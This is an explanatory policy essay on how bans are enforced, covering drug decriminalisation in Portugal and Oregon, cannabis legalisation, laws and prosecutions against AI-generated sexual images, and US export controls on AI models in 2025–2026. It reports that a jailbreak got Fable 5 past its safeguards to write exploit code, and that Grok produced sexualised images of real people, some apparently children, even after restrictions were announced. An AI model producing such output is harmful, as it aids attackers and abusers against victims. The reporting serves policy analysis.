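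*What Can We Learn From the Portuguese Decriminalization of Illicit Drugs?* (Hughes and Stevens, 2010) compared Portugal with Spain and Italy, which had already made drug use an administrative offence and changed their laws little in this period. Arrests for drug crimes in Portugal fell from over 14,000 in 2000 to between 5,000 and 5,500 a year. The commissions opened about 6,000 cases a year, covering about 2.5 per cent of the people who used drugs, so the police did not use the milder law to bring in more people. The share of adults who had used any illegal drug in the past year rose from 3.4 per cent in 2001 to 3.7 per cent in 2007. Past-year cannabis use also rose in Spain and more than doubled in Italy. Injecting fell in Portugal from an estimated 3.5 to 2.0 people per 1,000, while estimates of problem drug use rose in Italy.

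Campaigners drew opposite conclusions from these results. The lawyer Glenn Greenwald, in a 2009 report for Cato, called the reform a "resounding success". Manuel Pinto Coelho, a Portuguese doctor who runs abstinence-based treatment, called it a disastrous failure. Hughes and Stevens (2012), in *A resounding success or a disastrous failure*, checked both accounts against the data and found that each writer had picked the surveys and years that supported his view.

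The dispute over deaths is the clearest example. Greenwald compared about 400 drug-related deaths in 1999 with 290 in 2006. Pinto Coelho pointed to a 45 per cent rise between 2006 and 2007. Both relied on a count of dead people who tested positive for a drug, whether or not it had killed them. That count rises when pathologists run more tests. Deaths that doctors attributed to drugs fell after 2001, then rose slightly from 2005 but stayed well below the starting level. Hughes and Stevens credit the wider treatment services more than the law, though less fear of arrest may have helped people seek treatment.

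Portugal has since become stricter. A 2008 Supreme Court judgment made it a crime again to hold more than ten days' supply, even for personal use, and *20 years of Portuguese drug policy* describes growing punishment of users since then, including jail sentences. Overdose deaths rose 16 per cent in 2023, to 80 (Donn, *Overdose deaths increase by 16%*). That is about 7.5 deaths per million inhabitants, compared with about 17 in the EU, based on the 7,653 deaths in *Drug-induced deaths* (2026) by the EU's drugs agency, EUDA. The agency warns that countries count differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

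### Oregon's Measure 110

Oregon's voters approved Measure 110 in November 2020, and it took effect on 1 February 2021. It replaced criminal penalties for drug possession with a small fine and moved money into treatment. Most people who got a ticket ignored it, hardly any called the health line, and the new treatment places were slow to open. Overdose deaths rose by about 50 per cent in 2021, and drug use on the streets of Portland became a national news story. In March 2024 the legislature voted to make possession a crime again from September.

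Economists disagree about whether the measure caused any of those deaths. Spencer estimated that it caused 182 extra deaths in 2021, an increase of 23 per cent, while Joshi and colleagues found no effect. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither study properly accounted for fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin. Fentanyl spread across the United States from east to west and became common in Oregon's drug supply in the first half of 2021, just as the measure took effect.

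Zoorob and colleagues used other states to estimate how many people would have died in Oregon without the measure. Their simplest model gave 1.83 extra deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year, or about 310 over 2021 and 2022. When they accounted for the amount of fentanyl in circulation, measured by its share of the drugs that police sent to laboratories, the estimate changed to about 87 fewer deaths, with a range from 289 fewer to 117 more. When they added fentanyl to Spencer's model, his result also became too small to distinguish from chance.

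This does not settle the question, because the range is wide enough to include a fairly serious harm. Measure 110 also changed what police seized, which weakens the fentanyl measure. If officers stopped sending in small amounts of methamphetamine from possession arrests, fentanyl's share would rise without any more fentanyl on the street, and the adjustment would hide part of Measure 110's effect. The other fentanyl measures come from police seizures too. Still, *It wasn't here, and now it is. It's everywhere* reports that fentanyl deaths in the western states had already risen 94 per cent between July 2019 and December 2020, before Measure 110 took effect. Fentanyl is the likelier cause of most of the rise in Oregon's overdose deaths.

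The effect of Oregon's reversal will be just as hard to judge. Overdose deaths fell by about a quarter nationwide in 2024, so a fall in Oregon after September of that year would be weak evidence that the new law worked.

### Legal cannabis and the illegal trade

Colorado and Washington voted to legalise cannabis for adults in 2012, and about half the states have now done so. Portugal's reform and Measure 110 left selling a crime, but the cannabis laws legalised supply and gave illegal dealers legal competitors.

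In Colorado the competition mostly worked. A market study for the state's Department of Revenue concluded in 2018 that licensed shops had absorbed illegal sales to residents and visitors. Legal growers became efficient, and the average wholesale price fell from about $2,000 a pound in early 2015 to about $750 in 2024. Some illegal growers remained, but they increasingly supplied states where cannabis was still banned.

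California has done much worse. ERA Economics, a consultancy hired by the state's cannabis regulator, estimated that licensed sales covered only about 38 per cent of what Californians consumed in 2024, six years after the first legal shops opened. It put licensed production at 1.4 million pounds and unlicensed production at 11.4 million, about three times what the state consumes. Most of the surplus presumably goes to other states. High taxes and testing costs make legal cannabis more expensive, and more than half of California's cities and counties do not allow shops.

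After New York legalized cannabis in 2021, it issued licences so slowly that thousands of unlicensed shops opened. Most faced little risk until 2024, when the state let officials padlock them. New York City then closed more than 1,000.

Cheap, convenient legal shops drew customers away from dealers, much as streaming drew listeners away from piracy. The closures in New York worked better once customers had legal shops to go to.

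Legalising cannabis also increased its use. *Impacts of recreational cannabis legalization on cannabis use* (Zellers et al., 2022) compared identical twins who lived in different states and found that the twin in a state with legal cannabis used it about 20 per cent more often. Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so this rules out many other explanations, though a keen user might choose to live in a legal state. The results for teenagers are milder. *Against the stream*, an article that favours decriminalisation, cites a review linking looser cannabis laws to a slight increase in use among the young, and a 38-country study that found an increase only after five years and mainly in girls.

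### The case for a leaky ban

Defenders of prohibition argue that a ban can work without eliminating a drug, because it makes the drug more expensive, harder to find and less respectable, so fewer people start. Alcohol consumption in the 1920s seems to have stayed about a third below its pre-Prohibition level even when enforcement was at its weakest. British use of legal highs fell by two-fifths after they were banned, although street dealers went on selling them. About 135 million Americans drink alcohol in a given month, while about 2 million use cocaine. Those drugs differ in many ways besides their legal status, but cocaine would very likely have more users if supermarkets sold it.

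Opioid painkillers are the best recent example for defenders of prohibition. American doctors prescribed them far more freely from the late 1990s, and addiction and deaths rose with the legal supply. But the attempt to reduce that supply shows the danger of acting late. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin changed the pill so that users could not easily crush it. Alpert, Powell and Pacula, in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), found that heroin deaths then rose fastest in the states where people had misused OxyContin most.

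A ban probably lowers the number of users, especially casual ones, and works best before many people depend on the drug. The case for prohibition is weaker on harm, because the remaining users buy stronger drugs of unknown potency from criminals, and some go to prison. Whether the drop in use outweighs these harms depends on the drug. Many people who dislike the drug war would still say it does for heroin, but most Americans now say it doesn't for cannabis.

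### Who gets arrested for cannabis

Cannabis arrests are the best-documented case of selective enforcement in any of these regimes. *A Tale of Two Countries* (2020) uses FBI data and was published by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group that supports legalisation. It reports that in 2018 police arrested 568 of every 100,000 Black Americans for possessing cannabis, and 156 of every 100,000 white Americans. The Black arrest rate was 3.6 times the white rate, although surveys find that the two groups use cannabis at similar rates. It was higher in every state, and more than nine times as high in Montana and Kentucky, though Montana's ratio is based on small numbers because few Black people live there.

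These figures give two different values of p for the same offence. About 16 per cent of Americans used cannabis in 2018. If that share applied to both groups, the yearly chance of arrest was

156 / 16,000 ≈ 1 in 103 for a white user, and

568 / 16,000 ≈ 1 in 28 for a Black user.

Police bias is one explanation for the racial gap in cannabis arrests. Another is that police patrol some neighbourhoods much more heavily, often because of other crime, and find cannabis when they search people there. How people buy the drug also matters. Ramchand, Pacula and Iguchi (2006), in *Racial differences in marijuana-users' risk of arrest in the United States*, found that Black users were about twice as likely as white users to buy outdoors and three times as likely to buy from a stranger, both of which make arrest more likely. The outcome is no fairer to the person arrested, who did the same thing as a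 white student buying from a friend indoors. But an agency can enforce a rule very unequally without intending to, by searching where it is easy to search. Research on procedural fairness suggests that such treatment also affects whether people obey the law.

Legalising cannabis reduced the number of arrests much more than it reduced the racial inequality in them. Cannabis arrests across the United States fell from more than 870,000 in 2007 to a little over 200,000 in 2023, although some police forces do not report their figures. In Colorado they fell 68 per cent between 2012 and 2019. Some offences remained, such as holding more than the legal limit or using cannabis under age, and in 2019 Colorado police still arrested Black people for these at about twice the rate of white people.

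## AI generators of sexual images

Copyright and arms export law were decades old when file sharing and printed guns arrived, but rules on AI-generated sexual images came after the tools had spread. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a closed model that turned written descriptions into realistic pictures, and barred sexual ones. That August Stability AI, a London company, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model of broadly similar ability. A rule on access could have worked only between those two dates, a period of less than five months, and no legislature passed one. The first US federal law on AI-generated sexual images came in May 2025, so it was the first AI ban enacted when anyone could already copy the capability.

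Some AI-generated sexual images are deepfakes of real adults who never agreed to them. "Nudify" apps make these from ordinary photographs, nearly always of women. The rest show children, and many countries' laws on child abuse images already covered them.

### What each rule targets

A legislature can restrict the model, the tools built on it, the people who use those tools, the images they make or the platforms that host the images.

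| Rule | What it restricts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, criminal offences, since May 2025 | Publishing intimate images without consent, or threatening to | User |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty, since May 2026 | Leaving such images online after a valid request | Platform |
| UK intimate image offences, 2024 and 2026 | Sharing a deepfake, making one or asking for one | User |
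| UK child abuse image laws | Possessing or distributing the images, however someone made them | Image |
| UK tool offences, 2026 | Making or supplying generators meant for child abuse images or fake intimate images | Tool |
| EU AI Act ban, since 2 December 2026 | Selling, supplying or using AI systems that produce either kind of image | Tool |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether a camera or an AI model produced it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake image of an adult and keeps it private.

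The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. According to the FTC (2026), a platform must offer a way to request removal and take down the image, along with any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can cost the platform up to $53,088. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can use a dedicated website to report a platform that misses the deadline. EFF objects that the Act has no penalty for false requests, so a platform with only 48 hours to decide may delete lawful pictures to be safe.

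Britain has legislated on more of these targets than the United States has. The Youth Justice Legal Centre (YJLC) says that in England and Wales, possessing a sexual image of a child is illegal however it was made. Sharing a deepfake became an offence in January 2024, and a 2025 act made it an offence to create or request one, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse*.

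The newest British offences apply to tools. Adapting or distributing AI models designed to generate child abuse images is now punishable by up to five years in prison, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on separate offences covering nudify tools. The word "purported" presumably extends these offences to sellers whose tools do not work as advertised.

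These offences depend on what a tool is for. An ordinary image model remains legal, and prosecutors have to show that someone made or adapted a particular file for abuse. Proving this should be fairly easy when a seller advertises the purpose and much harder when the file is on a private disk.

The EU bans AI systems that produce child abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits putting such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the ban probably does not apply to someone running a model at home. Home use would then fall to national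 criminal law, but AI-generated child abuse images are not illegal in every member state, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed.

Minnesota has tried to ban nudification technology itself. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in July 2026 to block the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt and is no admirer of Musk, thinks xAI is right that the law is far too broad.

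None of these rules bans general-purpose image models. Such a ban would affect advertisers and illustrators, and it would come too late for the copies people already have. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the IWF calls on governments to require that new AI systems be unable to produce abuse images, and reports a poll in which 82 per cent of British adults supported making "uncensored" AI safe by design. The requirement would apply only to future models.

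### Prosecutions

Police have mostly caught people who left evidence on someone else's online service. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation across 19 countries against a group that distributed AI-generated child abuse images. It had identified 273 suspects through their use of an online platform run by a Danish man whom police had already arrested. In 2024 a British court sentenced a man from Bolton to 18 years in prison. He had sold such images, some based on photographs of real children, and an undercover officer had posed as a customer.

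In April 2026, the Justice Department announced the first conviction under the Take It Down Act. An Ohio man pleaded guilty to offences that included publishing fake sexual images of women he knew. Such cases remain rare compared with the number of victims. Refuge's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* covers Britain, where the National Police Chiefs' Council considers the offence vastly under-reported.

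A Wisconsin case shows how much detection depends on whether someone shares the images. Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated images of child abuse, and with sending one to a minor. He had sent it over Instagram, and Instagram's owner, Meta, reported the message, according to Techlicious. Investigators then searched his devices, which they probably would never have done if he had sent nothing, and found hundreds more images.

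The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge on 25 August 2026. The court relied on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects private possession of obscene material at home, and on a 2002 ruling about images that involve no real child. The other three charges were not part of the appeal. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that a concurring judge thought courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance.

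In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) stresses that the ruling protects only images that depict no real person and stay in the home. British law has no equivalent protection. In the three states under that appeals court, the federal penalty F for such private possession is now zero. The British penalty is severe, but p is still low for anyone who runs a model offline and shares nothing. The British ban on possession mainly helps police once something else has led them to the suspect.

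### Suits against nudify sites

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites under California's general law on unfair business practices. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025 the suit had shut down ten of them or made them unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop. Others remained in business, and the operators Chiu could not identify had little reason to answer a court in San Francisco.

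The FTC took a similar approach in May 2026, when it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools because they had no process for victims to request removal. A site could in principle comply by adding a form, then continue producing images. The Take It Down Act does not ban the tools, so the FTC had to treat the sites as platforms.

Sites that generate sexual images with AI depend on large companies. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, examined 85 of them. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and 54 used Google's sign-in. Together the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, and Indicator estimated that they might earn up to $36 million a year. Its findings suggest a few companies could make the sites much harder to run, though operators can move to less scrupulous suppliers, as pirate sites did.

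App stores can also block these tools. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group that investigates technology companies, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people in photographs. It put their combined downloads at 705 million, but many of the apps had other uses, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people misused them. After the group raised the matter, Apple removed 28 apps and Google suspended 31. Both stores already prohibited such apps, so the main problem was poor enforcement.

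Sellers can return quickly after a platform removes their advertisements. Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025, alleging that it had repeatedly evaded Meta's checks to advertise nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had been removing the advertisements, but the company kept opening new accounts.

### MrDeepfakes and Civitai

MrDeepfakes was the largest website for sexual deepfakes. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted about 43,000 videos of some 3,800 people on it, with more than 1.5 billion views. In April 2024 the site blocked British visitors after the government announced plans to criminalise the making of deepfakes. It closed in May 2025 without a court order. Its operators said that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently and that they had lost data. In September 2025, after almost two years of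 litigation, an Australian court ordered a man to pay a penalty of A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent women on the site.

The closure removed a huge public archive and a forum where people bought and sold videos. It did not remove copies from users' computers, and other sites still host such material. But some viewers probably stopped looking, as some people did after piracy sites were blocked in Britain.

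Civitai, a website for sharing image models, had a more direct role in spreading the capability. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) examined public listings there and on Hugging Face, and found almost 35,000 models made to imitate identifiable people, downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of these models, 96 per cent depicted women, from famous actors to people with small followings on social media. Many listings indicated that the models were intended for making sexual images. The download count doesn't measure how people used the files, or how often one person downloaded several.

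In May 2025 Civitai lost its card payment processor, which objected to its explicit content. Later that month Civitai banned models of real people, citing payment companies and new laws, including the Take It Down Act. The Act does not require the removal of models, so the payment companies probably had more influence than the statute. They could cut off Civitai's income within days, without proving anything in court.

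By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face, many of which users had copied from Civitai before the ban. If the total before the ban was close to the number that Hawkins and colleagues found, about one in seven had reappeared publicly within two months. The share that survived must be higher, since nobody can count private copies. Still, visitors to Civitai could no longer find a model of a particular actor with a simple search.

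### Grok

The largest known surge of AI-generated sexual images came from a closed service, xAI's chatbot Grok, which also runs on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and it published the results as replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or some 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear, so many of the images would not have met the legal definition of an intimate image.

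Regulators acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general followed two days later. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January. In February French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices, and data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland began their own inquiries.

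X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and within another week it announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothes. After the announcement, Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in 45 of their first 55 attempts, even though they told it that the people in the photographs had not consented.

Police have also arrested several people over child abuse images made with Grok, in some cases after X reported them (Masnick, 2026, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem*). Victims have sued xAI, and xAI has sued one of its users. These arrests and lawsuits were much easier because Grok is a closed model.

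### What the counts show

The IWF's figures cover images and videos that its analysts found and judged criminal. In 2024 they found about 7,000 AI-generated items, only 13 of them videos. In 2025 they found 8,029, of which 3,443 were videos, so still images fell to about 4,500 while the total rose 14 per cent. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 in all of 2025.

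The IWF acknowledges that these numbers depend heavily on where analysts look and what the public reports. Finding one large collection can change a year's total. The mix of still images and video is more informative. Developers released several open-weight video models in 2025, and the IWF thinks that people who had made still images turned to video. They adopted it almost immediately, in the year before Britain's tool offences and the EU ban took effect.

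Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of faked images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images were made with ordinary editing, not AI, and more children may know about the service now. But the figures do not suggest that casual access to AI generators has shrunk overall. The closures more likely slowed its growth.

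In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity, and X had removed none after three weeks. X could be held liable for ignoring a copyright notice, but nothing then forced it to follow its own policy. The Take It Down Act sets a deadline for platforms to remove images that victims report, even if the victims don't own the copyright, so removal from large platforms should be faster. Smaller sites abroad may ignore the law.

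### Whether casual access is the main problem

The rules have made it somewhat harder to find these tools by accident and easier to get an image removed from a major platform. They have had little effect on determined users who run models privately, because app stores, payment companies and removal deadlines don't affect what people make at home. The IWF describes people who spend months mastering their methods and produce images that analysts often cannot tell from photographs.

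Defenders of the rules reply that casual users cause most of the harm. A teenager who undresses a classmate's picture on a phone would probably not learn to run a model to do it. In a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child protection charity, 2 per cent admitted to making a deepfake nude of someone, and 70 per cent of those had got the app from an app store. Only about two dozen people admitted to making one, but the result is consistent with the Grok episode, in which use surged when people could make the images by replying to a post, and the company could limit it. A deepfake also does much of its damage when classmates or colleagues see it, and reaching them usually requires a platform.

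For deepfakes of people the maker knows, the reply is probably right. The reply is weaker for the most prolific and most extreme material. The NPCC knows of one deepfake creator who posted more than 1,800 videos. Of the AI-generated child abuse videos the IWF assessed, 65 per cent fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 33 per cent of still images. Much of that material draws on photographs of real victims, who are harmed again even if it circulates only among offenders.

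Chiu's office found that the nudify sites he sued relied on adapted versions of open-source image models, so an operator who loses one site still has the model and can open another. Regulators, payment companies and app stores therefore have to repeat the same work to keep casual users out for as long as the trade is profitable.

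## Open-weight language models and the export controls of 2025 and 2026

Legislators wrote the rules on AI-generated sexual images after the tools had reached private computers. With language models, the US government tried to act while the most capable ones were still closed. It used export controls, which it had once applied to encryption and still applies to gun files.

### The January 2025 rule

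On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes controls on advanced chips and on certain closed model weights. BIS's predecessor stopped requiring permits for published encryption code in 2000. Under the new rule, companies would need a licence to send the most capable closed weights abroad, unless they qualified for an exception. One exception let companies based in the US and certain allied countries export to anywhere not under an arms embargo.

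The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations (single additions or multiplications), according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It did not apply to published weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, points out that the rule also exempted closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model.

BIS exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. The exemption also followed export law's usual treatment of public information. A licence requirement would have achieved little, since foreigners can download published weights without an American exporter. The same reasoning covers closed models weaker than the best open ones, because a foreign buyer could download a better model for free.

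Together, the two exemptions meant that each closed model would have stayed under control roughly until open-weight developers overtook it. As under the encryption rule of 2000, a company that could not send its weights to one customer in an embargoed country could lawfully publish them to the whole world.

At first, the exemption for published weights made little difference, because no leading open-weight model came near the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3.2 model in 2025, about 4% of the threshold. Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Some of the best closed models may also have fallen below the threshold. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, but calls that figure speculative.

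Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department said that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the department had taken none of the steps needed for a formal repeal, so the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. A month later the department restricted two AI models, but it did so by writing to a single company.

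### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its skill at finding software flaws made a wider release too risky. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block most requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic restricted it to trusted partners who defend computer systems. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through this programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

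Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of phrasing requests that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials described the jailbreak to Anthropic only verbally. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

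The 2025 rule would have controlled the transfer of a model's weights. The June letter treated the use of a hosted model as an export, although users receive only the model's answers, not its weights. It also counted access by foreigners inside the country as an export, as the encryption controls had done. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that foreign-born people make up as much as 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading US laboratories, and concludes that a ban on foreigners' access locks out most of the engineers. That probably overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers have become citizens.

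**Saturday 13 June.** Z.ai, a Beijing company, released a new model, GLM-5.2, to subscribers of its coding service.

**Sunday 14 June.** Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

On Monday 15 June, talks between Anthropic and the Trump administration ended without an agreement, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

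On Tuesday 16 June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The file is 1.51 terabytes (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The description in Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* includes the promise "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

On Friday 26 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners.

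On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. His letter said a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access the next day.

### What the order changed

Anthropic had to make concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and a share of its computing power for testing. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick's letter made it a condition that the company look for security risks and deal with them.

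It is less clear that the order kept a dangerous ability from anyone. When Anthropic repeated the test on other models, every one it tried could write the same demonstration code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which had published the weights of the previous version. Anthropic badly wanted its product back, which is a reason for caution about its tests. But the Commerce Department's own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. The better argument for the order is that on 12 June nobody could be sure how far the jailbreak went, and a pause gave officials time to find out. Whether it was fair to single out one company is a separate dispute.

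Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the timing of GLM-5.2's release was no coincidence, and that Z.ai was courting customers who had just seen access to American models cut off overnight. This may explain some of the marketing, but not the model itself, since a system of that size takes much longer than a day to train. Customers had also been moving to Chinese models for some time. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, so the share among all users is likely to be lower.

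GLM-5.2 was not a replacement for Fable 5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared its overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the April version of Mythos.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building such attacks. The model refused none of them, though it refused most openly malicious requests. Fable 5 had lost its worldwide service over a much smaller lapse. The department published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, but there was no company it could order to switch the model off.

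Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The score for added ability would be low if weaker, widely available models can do the same thing. The same jailbreak will therefore count as less serious as open-weight models improve, even though the closed model is no safer. The 2025 rule also depended on what open-weight models could do.

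### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights by 27 July. That gave governments up to eleven days to test the model before anyone could download it. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the model's hacking ability and published their results on 23 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they called the findings preliminary.

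The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI's earlier run had given GLM-5.2 21 per cent, so a gap of a few points means little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

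The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable closed US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7, for the two best |

A single success matters more than the average suggests, because someone with the weights can try as often as they can afford to. If the chance of success is 0.1 on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

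1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 65 per cent after 10 attempts and 90 per cent after 22. But ten attempts are too few to pin down the success rate, which could be below 1 per cent or above 40. The simulated network also had no defenders, and failed attempts set off no alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might alert the people whose job is to stop the next one. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it a way in.

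Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting any of this, and people who have the published weights can remove the safeguards. By mid-August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) listed Kimi K3 among openly distributed models. In October Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without cyberattack material.

### Proposals to ban Chinese models

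In late July, reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and the company replied within days.

Anthropic said that it had never called for such a ban and did not think one would make the country safer. It worries first that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. Such a government would not need American customers or published weights. Anthropic also worries that criminals or terrorists will misuse a model, and legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be among them.

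Becker's model supports the second point. Companies are much easier to catch and fine than people who run a copy at home, so the ban would work best on the users who pose the least danger.

Anthropic wants three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in them. The third would bind Anthropic as well. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part.

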